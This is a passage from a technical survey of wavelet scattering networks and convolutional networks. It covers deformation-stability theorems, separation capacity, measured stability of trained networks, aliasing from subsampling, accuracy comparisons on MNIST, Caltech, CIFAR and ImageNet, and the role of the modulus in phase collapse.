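The argument relies on wide filters having widely spaced stripes, and training does not impose such a rule. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, therefore start from a much larger class of networks. The filters can be wavelets, random patterns or learned weights. The nonlinearity can be a modulus, a ReLU or any other function with limited steepness, and each layer can make its own choice. The theory includes subsampling and average pooling, but not max pooling. (They also correct a condition in Mallat's theorem: in $d$ dimensions his proof needs a gradient of at most $1/(2d)$, so 1/4 for images.)

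In these networks, deeper features are less sensitive to image shifts if the layers pool. When each layer halves the grid's resolution, a 4-pixel shift in the image is an eighth of a grid step after five layers. Without pooling, the features shift with the image at any depth.

For deformations, Wiatowski and Bölcskei use a two-step argument. If the network does not increase distances, then

$$\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\|\le\|x_\tau-x\|,$$

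where $\Phi(x)$ is the network's feature vector. All that remains is to bound the right-hand side, which concerns only pixels. This is possible for images without very fine detail, and for "cartoon" images made of smooth regions with sharp boundaries. The proof needs no information about the filters, and they conclude that the structure of the network guarantees the result.

Because the theorem is so general, it explains little about what trained networks do well. Unprocessed pixels satisfy the same inequality, with $\Phi(x)=x$, so the theorem doesn't explain why a network's features would be better than pixels. It is also uninformative in the case that Mallat's theorem handles best. When fine stripes stretch by 2%, bright pixels land on dark ones, so $\|x_\tau-x\|$ is large even though the scattering coefficients hardly change.

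Learned weights loosen the bound further. If each of ten layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, the bound for the whole network is a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, even if no real image triggers the worst case in every layer. The bound therefore allows a deformation that changes the pixels by 1% of the image's norm to change the output by about ten times that norm. Shrinking the weights of a ReLU network can stop every layer from increasing distances, but the final classifier then needs weights 1,024 times as large to produce the same outputs.

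Bietti and Mairal (2019) faced the same issue in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, which, as Petrini and colleagues describe it, extends the scattering approach to more common convolutional networks. Their tool is the kernel method, in which a fixed, very large feature map $\Phi$ comes first and learning only chooses a weight vector $w$. The output is $f(x)=\langle w,\Phi(x)\rangle$, and so

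$$|f(x_\tau)-f(x)|\le\|w\|\,\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\|.$$

This separates the architecture from the training. The second factor depends only on the fixed map, so mathematicians can study it much as Mallat studied scattering. Training affects the bound only through $\|w\|$. If fitting the training images requires a large $\|w\|$, the bound on the output can be too loose to be useful even when the map is very stable.

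Other extensions keep the wavelets but change the norm or the pooling. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) measures a signal's size with $q$-th powers instead of squares. It proves deformation bounds for $1<q\le2$ and leaves $q=1$ open, but suggests that the bound most likely fails there. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, study max pooling, which the general theory had left out. Their networks take the maximum of a wavelet response over a limited range of transformations, such as small rotations. A slightly tilted 6 then has nearly the same features as an upright one, while an upside-down 6 can still count as a 9. The paper derives explicit bounds on how much a single pooled coefficient changes when the image rotates, stretches or shears.

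### Stable features may fail to separate classes

Stability theorems alone cannot explain accuracy, because features that are zero for every image are perfectly stable but useless for classification. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* that the practical success of scattering networks remains poorly understood despite these theorems. They use "scattering network" broadly, for any network that the general theory of 2015 covers.

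Their measure goes back to a counting theorem by Thomas Cover. Take $N$ images and divide them into two classes in every possible way, which gives $2^N$ labellings. A linear classifier with no constant term can realise only some of them. If the images are in general position, meaning that their feature vectors have no accidental linear dependence, and each has $M$ features, the number is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

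With two features and four images, this is $2(1+3)=8$ of the 16 labellings, or half. With five images, it is only 10 of 32. The separation capacity is the largest $N$ for which the classifier can realise at least half of the labellings, for almost every choice of $N$ images. It equals $2M$ when the feature vectors are in general position. The 3,472 scattering coefficients of a 32×32 greyscale image therefore give a capacity of at most 6,944 images.

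The capacity can be much lower if the features repeat one another. For example, a filter applied to a signal on a ring of eight positions might pass only the even frequencies. Each of these waves repeats after four positions, so the filtered signal does too. Applying a ReLU or modulus at each position keeps the repetition, and so does every later convolution, so at most four of the output's eight numbers can be distinct. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that scattering networks with low capacity exist, while ones with high capacity are easy to build. For signals on a ring, they recommend filters whose frequencies avoid this kind of regular pattern, and nonlinearities that are not polynomials. They also recommend letting the features spread over all available dimensions within the first few layers.

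Pooling generally lowers the capacity, but the 2015 theory needs it for shift invariance, so a designer has to give up some ability to separate images in return for stability. The capacity does not determine how much to give up, because it counts meaningless labellings the same as useful ones. Most labellings of a photograph collection are meaningless, and a classifier gains nothing from separating two copies of the same cat that differ by a small shift. A useful representation loses the meaningless distinctions and keeps the others.

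### How stable are trained networks?

Measuring stability in a trained network requires a comparison. Training on more data makes a network's output react more strongly to small changes of the image in general, so a strong reaction to a deformation might not be specific to deformations. Petrini and colleagues therefore divide the response to a deformation by the response to noise:

$$R=\frac{\big\langle\|f(x_\tau)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}.$$

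Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, and the angle brackets stand for the median over test images and random deformations or noise. The noise $\eta$ is random in every pixel and as large as the average pixel change that the deformations cause. If $R=1$, the network is as sensitive to deformations as to noise. Because $R$ is a ratio of squared changes, $R=0.01$ means that a typical deformation changes the output a tenth as much as noise does.

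The deformations were random combinations of smooth sine waves that left the image border in place. The typical displacement at the centre was one pixel. With much smaller displacements, the result depended on how the program interpolated between pixels.

Before training, $R$ was close to 1 for all the data sets and architectures tested. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNet and EfficientNet, two families of deep convolutional networks, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Standard training often includes shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of the images, but leaving these out changed the result only mildly. $R$ fell steadily from layer to layer, so no single layer was responsible for the drop.

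Simpler networks did not gain this stability. In a fully connected network, which has no sliding filters, training on the full data set made $R$ larger. In LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, $R$ reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other data sets.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the logarithms of $R$ and of the test error had a correlation of 0.97. The error was about $0.2\sqrt R$, or 2% at $R=0.01$ and 6% at $R=0.1$. Depth and the presence of skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, were much worse predictors of the error.

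The values of $R$ near 1 before training are a problem for any explanation based on architecture alone. General theorems such as Wiatowski and Bölcskei's apply to random filters as much as to trained ones, but with random initial weights these networks were about as sensitive to deformations as to noise. The wavelets in a scattering transform guarantee its stability to deformations without training, whereas a convolutional network has to learn its relative stability, which on CIFAR-10 took at least about a thousand training images. With more images $R$ kept falling, for ResNet roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the training set.

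Petrini and colleagues also looked at the two halves of the ratio separately, each measured against the typical difference between the outputs for two test images. Sensitivity to noise always rose with more training data. Sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither correlated with test error nearly as well as their ratio. This goes against the simple idea that good networks are calm in all directions, as the scattering inequality $\|Sx-Sy\|\le\|x-y\|$ might suggest. (The two are not in strict conflict, because the inequality limits absolute changes and the measurement concerns changes relative to the spread of the outputs.)

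Their explanation is that an accurate classifier must change its output sharply at the boundary between two classes. Suppose the correct label depends on only one direction in the space of images, and two training images from different classes lie close to the boundary on opposite sides but far apart in irrelevant directions. A network can fit both images with a gentle slope if it responds to the irrelevant directions. If it ignores them, it needs a steep step, but that step then extends along the whole boundary and helps the network classify new images. If small deformations are among the irrelevant directions, low $R$ and high sensitivity to noise occur together.

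A correlation across architectures does not show that stability improves accuracy, since a better network may differ in many ways. Pretraining an EfficientNet on ImageNet, for example, improved both its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its $R$. Petrini and colleagues cite work by Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) in which enforcing this kind of stability improved performance, which suggests that stability plays some causal role. All 15 architectures were convolutional or fully connected, so the relation may not hold for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them without a cascade of small sliding filters.

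Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured stability to another family of smooth deformations in 2018. According to Petrini and colleagues, they found that this stability can improve during training, especially in networks without pooling layers. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*. This need not contradict the theorem that shift invariance grows with depth only if layers pool. Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights followed by subsampling, so a network without pooling layers can learn filters that blur in a similar way. The theorem also concerns shifts of the whole image, whereas the experiments concern small local displacements.

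### Why a small shift can still change the answer

Other experiments seemed to show that trained networks are not stable at all. Petrini and colleagues cite Azulay and Weiss (2018), Zhang (2019) and an earlier study for the finding that a small shift of an image can change a network's output a lot. They object that the images in these tests either had very different statistics from the training images or lost a strip at the border through cropping. Cropping removes part of the image's content, so it is not a deformation. The objection limits what can be concluded from the tests about smooth deformations, but the failures still matter, because a camera that moves slightly also loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains one on the other.

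Subsampling is one cause of such failures, and the continuous theory largely leaves it out. Keeping every second pixel of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the row by one pixel first gives 0, 0, 0, 0. Fine stripes thus become uniformly white or black depending on a one-pixel shift. Engineers call this aliasing, and it happens whenever a pattern is too fine for the new grid. The sampling theorem sets the limit at two grid points per cycle.

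Max pooling gives the same output for this row before and after the shift, since every pair contains a 1 in both cases. But it fails on the coarser row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 before a shift by one pixel and 1, 1, 1, 1 after it, because every pair then contains a 1. Average pooling also fails on this row, giving 0, 1, 0, 1 before the shift and ½ everywhere after it. King and colleagues cite evidence that max pooling adds stability to shifts in some cases and sensitivity in others.

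The remedy is to blur before subsampling, as a scattering transform does when it applies $\phi_J$ before keeping one value every $2^J$ pixels. Blurring with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns the row 1, 0, 1, 0 into ½ everywhere, so it no longer matters which pixels the network keeps. The same blur turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1 into ¼, ¼, ¾, ¾, and keeping every second value then gives alternating ¼ and ¾ with or without the shift.

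In *Making convolutional networks shift-invariant again*, Zhang built such blurs into the downsampling steps of standard networks. He wanted to make the networks stable to shifts, and was surprised that they also became more accurate and more robust to noise. *WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the filters as rows of Pascal's triangle. For example, dividing the row 1, 2, 1 by 4 gives the weights above.

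Li and colleagues use wavelets for the same step. Their discrete wavelet transform splits each feature map into four maps of half the width: one with the coarse structure and three with fine details in different directions. The network passes on the coarse map and drops the other three. Along one row, the coarse values are

$$x^{\text{low}}_k=\sum_j l_{j-2k}\,x_j,$$

so the blur $l$ moves two pixels at a time. For the Haar wavelet, $l$ consists of two equal weights, and the layer amounts to average pooling with a different overall factor, which the row 0, 0, 1, 1 defeats. Longer wavelet filters separate coarse from fine structure more cleanly.

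Li and colleagues put these layers into three standard network families, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. They report higher accuracy on ImageNet, better results on a noisy version of it, and more resistance to six kinds of adversarial attack, in which an algorithm searches for small pixel changes that cause errors. They designed the layers to resist noise, so their results are weaker evidence about shifts than Zhang's. But the gain in accuracy suggests that ordinary training does not fully compensate for aliasing, even though a network could in principle learn to blur before each subsampling step.

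## How accurate is a classifier built on fixed wavelet features?

On handwritten digits, a standard classifier with fixed scattering features makes 43 mistakes in 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, a linear classifier on such features is wrong about 74% of the time. The features are stable to small shifts and deformations, which account for most of the variation among handwritten 3s, but photographs of dogs also differ in breed, pose, lighting and background. Accuracy also depends on the trained classifier, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which classifier was used and how many images it was trained on.

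### Digits and textures

In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat tested two classifiers on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits. One was a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, which draws curved boundaries between classes according to the distances between feature vectors. The other models each digit separately. For example, it averages the scattering features of all the training 3s, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which 3s vary most. It assigns a new image to the digit whose average is nearest, ignoring differences along that digit's own directions of variation. This suits scattering features because a small deformation changes them almost linearly, so a limited number of directions can cover many styles of handwriting.

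The table gives the percentage of errors on the test images.

| Training images | Pixels, SVM | Scattering, PCA | Scattering, SVM | Trained convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.21 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 3.11 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The fixed features do better than the trained network when labels are scarce. With all 60,000 training images, the SVM makes 43 mistakes and the trained network makes 53, a difference small enough to be due to chance. MNIST is an easy test, since an SVM on raw pixels gets 98.6% right. Bruna and Mallat made the test harder by rotating the digits at random. With 12,000 training images, the PCA classifier had an error of 4.4%, against 8.8% for a trained convolutional network.

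The texture tests used CUReT, which contains images of 61 materials photographed from different angles and in different light. With 46 training images per material, the PCA classifier had an error of 0.5% on first-order features and 0.2% when second-order features were added. Two specialised texture methods had errors of 1.53% and 2.4%. But the same PCA classifier reached 1% using the Fourier power spectrum alone, and the comparison included no trained deep network. The CUReT results therefore confirm that scattering describes textures well, but they provide little evidence about what training could add.

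### Photographs of objects

Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 are collections of object photographs in 101 and 256 categories. In *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2014) compared two scattering layers with the first layers of a network that Zeiler and Fergus trained on ImageNet. A linear SVM classified the output in both cases, using 30 training images per category for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

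| Features | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, 1 layer | 51.2 | 19.3 |
| Trained network, 1 layer | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| Scattering, 2 layers | 68.8 | 34.6 |
| Trained network, 2 layers | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| Trained network, 3 layers | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| Trained network, 7 layers | 85.5 | 72.6 |

At equal depth, scattering is slightly more accurate than a trained network on Caltech-101 and about five points less accurate on Caltech-256. Part of the shortfall may come from colour, because the scattering transform was applied only to greyscale versions of the Caltech-256 images. But comparing at equal depth favours scattering, because one scattering layer here contains wavelets at five scales, and a trained network would need several layers to reach the largest.

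Depth affects accuracy much more than either correction. Adding a third scattering layer did not reduce the errors, but layers three to seven of the trained network raised accuracy by 19 points on Caltech-101 and 33 on Caltech-256. Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre concluded that wavelets can account for the first two layers, which deal with translation, rotation and scale, and that later filters probably have to be learned.

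Oyallon and Mallat improved the accuracy of fixed features with roto-translation scattering, which also filters across orientations, and a stronger classifier. They took the logarithm of the coefficients, which turns a change in brightness into an added constant that the classifier can subtract. For each category, an algorithm then selected the coefficients that best predicted membership, keeping about one in thirty, and a Gaussian SVM classified the result. On Caltech-101, ordinary second-order scattering gave 70.0%. Filtering across orientations raised this to 74.5%, and selecting coefficients raised it to 79.9%. The selection uses labels, so the last 5.4 points come from learning. Selection added less than a point on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per category, compared with 30 for Caltech-101.

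Oyallon and Mallat compared their accuracy with methods that learn features from unlabelled images and with supervised networks:

| Data | Scattering | Best features learned without labels | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.6 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 65.4 |

The scattering design was the same for every collection, while the features learned without labels came from different methods on different collections. In 2014, learning without labels therefore improved accuracy only a little over features designed from known geometry, while learning with labels improved it a lot. The Caltech comparison is somewhat unfair to scattering because the supervised networks had already trained on ImageNet's million labelled photographs.

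Results on CIFAR-10 also show how much the classifier contributes. Guth and colleagues reported 72.3% accuracy for fixed scattering with a linear classifier. The Gaussian SVM on selected roto-translation features reached 82.3%. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon and colleagues put a network with three hidden layers of about 11,000 units on top of ordinary scattering and reached 84.7%, then the best result for features not learned from labels. That network takes an 8×8 grid with 243 channels as input, so it has roughly 400 million learned weights, several times as many as AlexNet. With that many learned weights, the system is hardly an unlearned baseline, even though its features are fixed.

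### Learned layers on top, tested on ImageNet

In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues trained a linear classifier on fixed scattering features, and its first choice was correct for 26.1% of ImageNet images (top-1 accuracy). Guth and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy, 27.0%. Random guessing would give 0.1%, so the features contain a good deal of information about the category, but much of it is not in a form that a linear classifier can use.

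Replacing the linear classifier with one that has two hidden layers of 4,096 units, as in AlexNet, raised the accuracy to 42.0%, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet itself. An older type of system had already reached 55.6% with hand-designed SIFT features. It summarized how each photograph's SIFT features differed from typical ones in a Fisher vector, then gave this vector to a trained classifier. SIFT resembles first-order scattering, so the wavelets are unlikely to be the main reason for the scattering system's low accuracy. That system lacked a good encoding step between the filters and the classifier.

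Oyallon and colleagues added such a step and trained it. Their scattering transform describes patches of about 16×16 pixels. Three 1×1 convolutions with 1,024 channels each then transform each description, and only the fully connected layers after them combine different positions. This system reached 57.0% accuracy, against 56.9% for the version of AlexNet they used. In AlexNet, a second-layer feature depends on a patch 32 pixels wide, and later features depend on much larger patches. Matching AlexNet with such small patches surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that a network needs wider context only in its last layers to reach this accuracy.

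The three 1×1 layers are still ordinary learned layers, and nobody had a mathematical account of what they do. Zarka and colleagues replaced them with an operation that has an exact definition. A learned linear step first reduces the 1,539 scattering channels of their version to 256. At each position, the network then approximates the resulting vector $\beta$ by a combination of a few columns of a learned matrix $D$, called a dictionary. The weights $\alpha$ of the combination should solve

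$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\|D\alpha-\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_m\alpha_m.$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second charges for every unit of weight, which drives most weights to zero. Of the 2,048 weights at a position, only about 4%, or some 80, stay above zero. Twelve layers compute this sparse code step by step:

$$\alpha_n=\rho\big(\alpha_{n-1}+D^{T}(\beta-D\alpha_{n-1})-\lambda_n\big),$$

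where $\rho$ is the ReLU. The difference $\beta-D\alpha_{n-1}$ is the part of the features that the current combination leaves unexplained. Each layer increases the weights of the columns that match this remainder, then subtracts a threshold $\lambda_n$, so that weak matches fall to zero. The threshold starts high and drops to $\lambda$ over the twelve layers. Zarka and colleagues proved that the procedure converges quickly under a condition on the dictionary, but the trained dictionary was far from meeting it: a quantity that had to be below ½ was about 60. They therefore checked the convergence numerically. After twelve steps, the relative squared error was 0.02, compared with 0.23 and 0.45 for two standard algorithms.

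With the same two-hidden-layer classifier as before, the sparse code raised accuracy from 42.0% to 59.2%, above AlexNet. With a linear classifier the gain was larger, from 26.1% to 51.6%. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce classification errors, and $D\alpha$ approximates $\beta$ poorly, with an error about half the norm of $\beta$. Yet the classifier does better with $D\alpha$ (56.9%) than with the original scattering features, so the discarded part must have been mostly variation within categories, which Zarka and colleagues call clutter.

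Ordinary training has a similar effect. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that trained networks shrink the differences between images of the same class, both on handwritten digits and on six harder datasets. A scattering transform shrinks only the differences caused by small deformations, and the dictionary shrinks others. The mathematics defines what the network computes with the dictionary, but the dictionary's 2,048 columns are learned and still need to be interpreted.

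Zarka and colleagues also let training choose a separate matrix in place of $D^{T}$. This raised the accuracy by 3.6 points, to 62.8%, but the layers no longer solved the minimisation problem, even approximately, so the mathematical description of them as a known algorithm no longer held.

Oyallon and colleagues improved accuracy with a hybrid network that again learns spatial filters. They put a 10-layer ResNet on top of the scattering transform and trained it with the same procedure as a complete ResNet-18. The hybrid has 12.8 million learned weights, similar to ResNet-18's 11.7 million. The table compares the ImageNet results.

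| System | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear classifier | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Scattering, two hidden layers | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| SIFT with Fisher vectors | 55.6 | 78.4 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 79.1 |
| Scattering, three 1×1 layers | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Scattering, sparse dictionary | 59.2 | 81.0 |
| Scattering, 10-layer ResNet | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 78.3 | 94.2 |

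### Results with few labels

If a scattering transform supplies stability that a network otherwise has to learn, it should help most when there are few training examples. Oyallon and colleagues tested this on small subsets of CIFAR-10, comparing a hybrid with a wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than a standard ResNet. They averaged the subset results over five random choices of images.

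| Training images | Hybrid | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9 | 34.7 |
| 500 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| 1,000 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| 50,000 | 93.1 | 95.7 |

The hybrid has a clear lead at 100 and 500 images. At 1,000, the lead is about as large as the statistical uncertainty, and on the full data the wide ResNet is more accurate. The hybrid loses its lead at roughly the number of images that Petrini and colleagues found ordinary networks need to learn relative stability. This fits the idea that scattering helps by providing stability in advance, although no experiment has tested the link directly.

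On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the hybrid reached 76.0% accuracy with 1,000 training images. The best earlier network trained only on labelled images reached 70.1%, even though its designers had used another 4,000 labelled images to choose its settings. A method that also learned from STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled images reached 75.4%.

### Are wavelets special?

A fixed transform without wavelets does better than fixed scattering on CIFAR-10. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports 90% accuracy using a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of any two images. The classifier labels a new image based on its similarity to each training image.

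The formula imitates the layers of a convolutional network. It starts by multiplying the colours at every position of one image with the colours at every position of the other. To imitate a 3×3 convolution, it adds up these products over matching 3×3 neighbourhoods. The counterpart of a ReLU layer replaces the product of two patches $x$ and $z$ by

$$\frac{\|x\|\,\|z\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\vartheta+(\pi-\vartheta)\cos\vartheta\big),$$

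where $\vartheta$ is the angle between the patches, treated as vectors. Up to a constant, this is the average result of applying random filters with a ReLU to both patches and multiplying the outputs. Repeating these steps and averaging over neighbouring positions gives the same similarity as an infinitely wide network with random weights. Only the final classifier learns from labels.

Random filters had done badly in earlier experiments; Oyallon and Mallat cite a random-filter network that reached only 53.2% on a grey version of CIFAR-10. The kernel has infinitely many filters, up to ten layers in the largest design, and whitening, a preprocessing step that uses statistics of the training images to even out the strength of coarse and fine patterns. Unlike ordinary scattering, it also combines all channels at every layer. Any of these differences could explain its lead of about five points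 over the best fixed-scattering result. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021), Thiry and colleagues came close to the kernel's accuracy with a single layer that compares an image with whitened patches from the training set.

Wavelets are therefore not necessary for good accuracy on CIFAR-10. Small local filters can work well even when they are random, if they are combined with pooling and a suitable nonlinearity. But the kernel's accuracy does not make it a better explanation of learned features. It has no list of features to compare with a trained network's channels, whereas every scattering coefficient has a scale and an orientation. The kernel also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a score for every pair of training images. CIFAR-10 requires 2.5 billion scores, and ImageNet would require more than a trillion.

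Training the weights of the same architecture still raised accuracy, to 96%, or to 93% when, like the kernel, it had only mirrored copies of the images as extra training data. Shankar and colleagues found that well-tuned networks beat their kernels on small data sets. Results with few labels are sensitive to such tuning, and the researchers who compared the hybrid with a wide ResNet at 100 and 500 images kept most of the settings designed for the full collection and mainly trained for longer. The hybrid's lead might therefore shrink against a network tuned for so little data.

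### How much does a match with AlexNet or ResNet-18 show?

AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet-18 from 2015, and neither is close to the best accuracy today. ResNet-200, a much deeper network of the same family, reaches 78.3% on ImageNet. By 2022 the best systems had passed 90%. CoCa, which Google researchers pretrained on billions of images before adapting it to ImageNet, reached 91.0%. ResNet-18 makes more than three times as many errors as CoCa.

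The match with ResNet-18 shows that a fixed scattering transform keeps enough information for a network to be right 69% of the time. A more accurate network might need details that the transform discards, such as whether edges of different colours coincide. The CIFAR-10 results give some reason to suspect this, since the best hybrid reached 93.1% and the best wide ResNet reached 96.0%. Oyallon and colleagues point out that years of work had gone into tuning the training of ordinary networks and almost none into hybrids, so the fixed filters may not account for the whole difference.

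Accuracy also depends on where the learned layers are placed. The 1×1 encoder and the dictionary both come after the whole wavelet cascade. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* reports that learning the channel mixing between the wavelet steps instead brings the ImageNet error below that of ResNet-18.

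## What has to be learned, and what does the nonlinearity do?

Guth and colleagues lowered a scattering network's ImageNet error from 73.0% to 35.9% by training only the channel mixing between its wavelet steps. Letting coefficients bypass the modulus lowered the error to 30.1%, close to ResNet-18's 30.2%. When they replaced the modulus with functions that preserve phase, the error on CIFAR-10 at least doubled, and they concluded that image classifiers work mainly by removing phases. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) swapped the phases of hidden activations between images and found that the predictions followed the image that supplied the phases, which seems to conflict with that conclusion.

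### The learned scattering network

Each layer combines a trained step with a fixed one:

$$x_{j+1}=\big|W P_j\, x_j\big|.$$

$P_j$ is the trained 1×1 convolution, which has complex weights and outputs at most 512 channels. $W$ then filters every channel with one Gaussian blur and a set of Morlet wavelets, in eight directions for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-10. In Guth's presentation of the network, the modulus applies only to the wavelet outputs, and the blurred copy passes through unchanged. The grid halves about every second layer, and a linear classifier follows 11 layers on ImageNet or eight on CIFAR-10.

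The mixing lets the network compare channels before it discards where they respond. For example, $P_j$ can subtract a map of green-edge strength from a map of red-edge strength. If the two kinds of edge always coincide and are equally strong, the difference and the next modulus are both zero. An ordinary scattering transform misses such coincidences. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) models the trained mixing weights as random draws from a learned distribution.

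A second version adds a skip connection, which passes on the wavelet outputs both with and without their phases:

$$x_{j+1}=\Big[\,\big|W P_j\, x_j\big|,\; W P_j\, x_j\Big].$$

The next mixing step can use either copy. Keeping the phases is useful when position helps to identify the image, as when the sky is at the top. The skip connection also allows several wavelet filters to be applied in a row with no modulus between them. Their combination covers a larger area and a narrower band of frequencies, so a later modulus can remove the effect of larger shifts.

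The table gives the percentage of errors. The ResNet is ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

| Test | Fixed scattering | Learned mixing | Learned mixing and skip | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.7 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 54.1 | 15.2 | 11.0 | 10.9 |

Learned mixing closes most of the gap between fixed scattering and ResNet-18, and the skip connection closes the rest. Some of the improvement credited to learned mixing may come from depth. The errors for fixed scattering are the same as those in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, where the transform had two orders and only three or four scales.

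The network needs no learned spatial filters, but it has far more weights than the networks it matches. On ImageNet, it has 36.0 million without the skip connection and 62.8 million with it, against 11.7 million for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the full version has 83.1 million, about 300 times as many as ResNet-20. It has so many weights because the fixed filters multiply the number of channels. Eight wavelets and a blur turn 512 channels into 4,608, and the skip connection doubles them to 9,216. Mixing these back down to 512 takes 4.7 million complex weights, or 9.4 million real ones, in a single layer.

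Guth and colleagues describe the modulus as the network's only nonlinearity, but their appendix includes a second one, which divides the values at each position by their combined size across channels after each mixing step. This division changes amplitudes but keeps phases, so it can't replace the modulus. The network has no learned biases before its final classifier, so training can't set thresholds in the layers before it.

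### What a shift does to a wavelet coefficient

A small shift $\tau$ turns the phase of a wavelet coefficient and barely changes its modulus. The angle is about $\xi\cdot\tau$, where $\xi$ is the wavelet's central frequency. Guth and colleagues prove that for a wavelet of norm 1,

$$\max_u\Big|\,x_\tau\star\psi(u)-e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}\,x\star\psi(u)\Big|\le\sigma\,|\tau|\,\|x\|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the band of frequencies that the wavelet passes. The approximation is good for shifts much smaller than $1/\sigma$, which is roughly the width of the wavelet itself.

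For uniform stripes 8 pixels apart, a shift of 2 pixels is a quarter of a period and multiplies the wavelet coefficient by $i$ or $-i$, depending on the direction. Four photographs of these stripes, each shifted 2 pixels further than the last, can therefore give the coefficients $1, i, -1, -i$ at the same position. Their mean is 0, but each has modulus 1, so their mean modulus is 1.

Suppose another class of images has the same stripes at half the contrast. Its coefficients are $0.5, 0.5i, -0.5, -0.5i$, which also have mean 0, but their mean modulus is 0.5. A linear classifier can separate the two classes by checking whether the modulus exceeds 0.75. It cannot separate them using the raw coefficients, because the lower-contrast class's coefficients lie inside the square formed by the higher-contrast class's coefficients.

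Soft-thresholding doesn't separate the class means. Shrinking the magnitude of every coefficient by 0.25 gives $0.75, 0.75i, -0.75, -0.75i$ for the first class and $0.25, 0.25i, -0.25, -0.25i$ for the second, so both means are still 0.

In phase collapse, a modulus removes these phases. This matters for photographs because objects can appear almost anywhere in them, so the average cat photograph and the average dog photograph are both nearly uniform images. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* reports that a linear classifier on raw pixels has an error rate of 60.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 7.4% on MNIST, where the digits are centred and their averages still look like digits.

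Another layer may still separate two classes that have the same average moduli after one layer. A response has a lower average modulus when it is concentrated in a few places, so Guth and colleagues interpret the trained mixing as a search for combinations of channels whose wavelet responses are more concentrated for some classes than for others.

### How ordinary filters and ReLUs compute a modulus

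Ordinary image networks use real numbers, but they can approximate a modulus with four filters. If $z$ is a complex wavelet coefficient, the filters measure its real part, its imaginary part and the negatives of both. Applying a ReLU to each and adding the results gives

$$|z|\approx\rho(\mathrm{Re}\,z)+\rho(-\mathrm{Re}\,z)+\rho(\mathrm{Im}\,z)+\rho(-\mathrm{Im}\,z)=|\mathrm{Re}\,z|+|\mathrm{Im}\,z|.$$

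For $z=3-4i$, the four ReLUs output 3, 0, 0 and 4. Their sum is 7, while the true modulus is 5. The sum always lies between $|z|$ and $\sqrt2\,|z|$, so it can still vary by up to 41% as a shift turns the phase. Eight filters, with phases 45° apart, reduce this variation to about 8%. With a continuous range of phases the result is exact:

$$|z|=\frac12\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\rho\big(\mathrm{Re}(e^{-i\alpha}z)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

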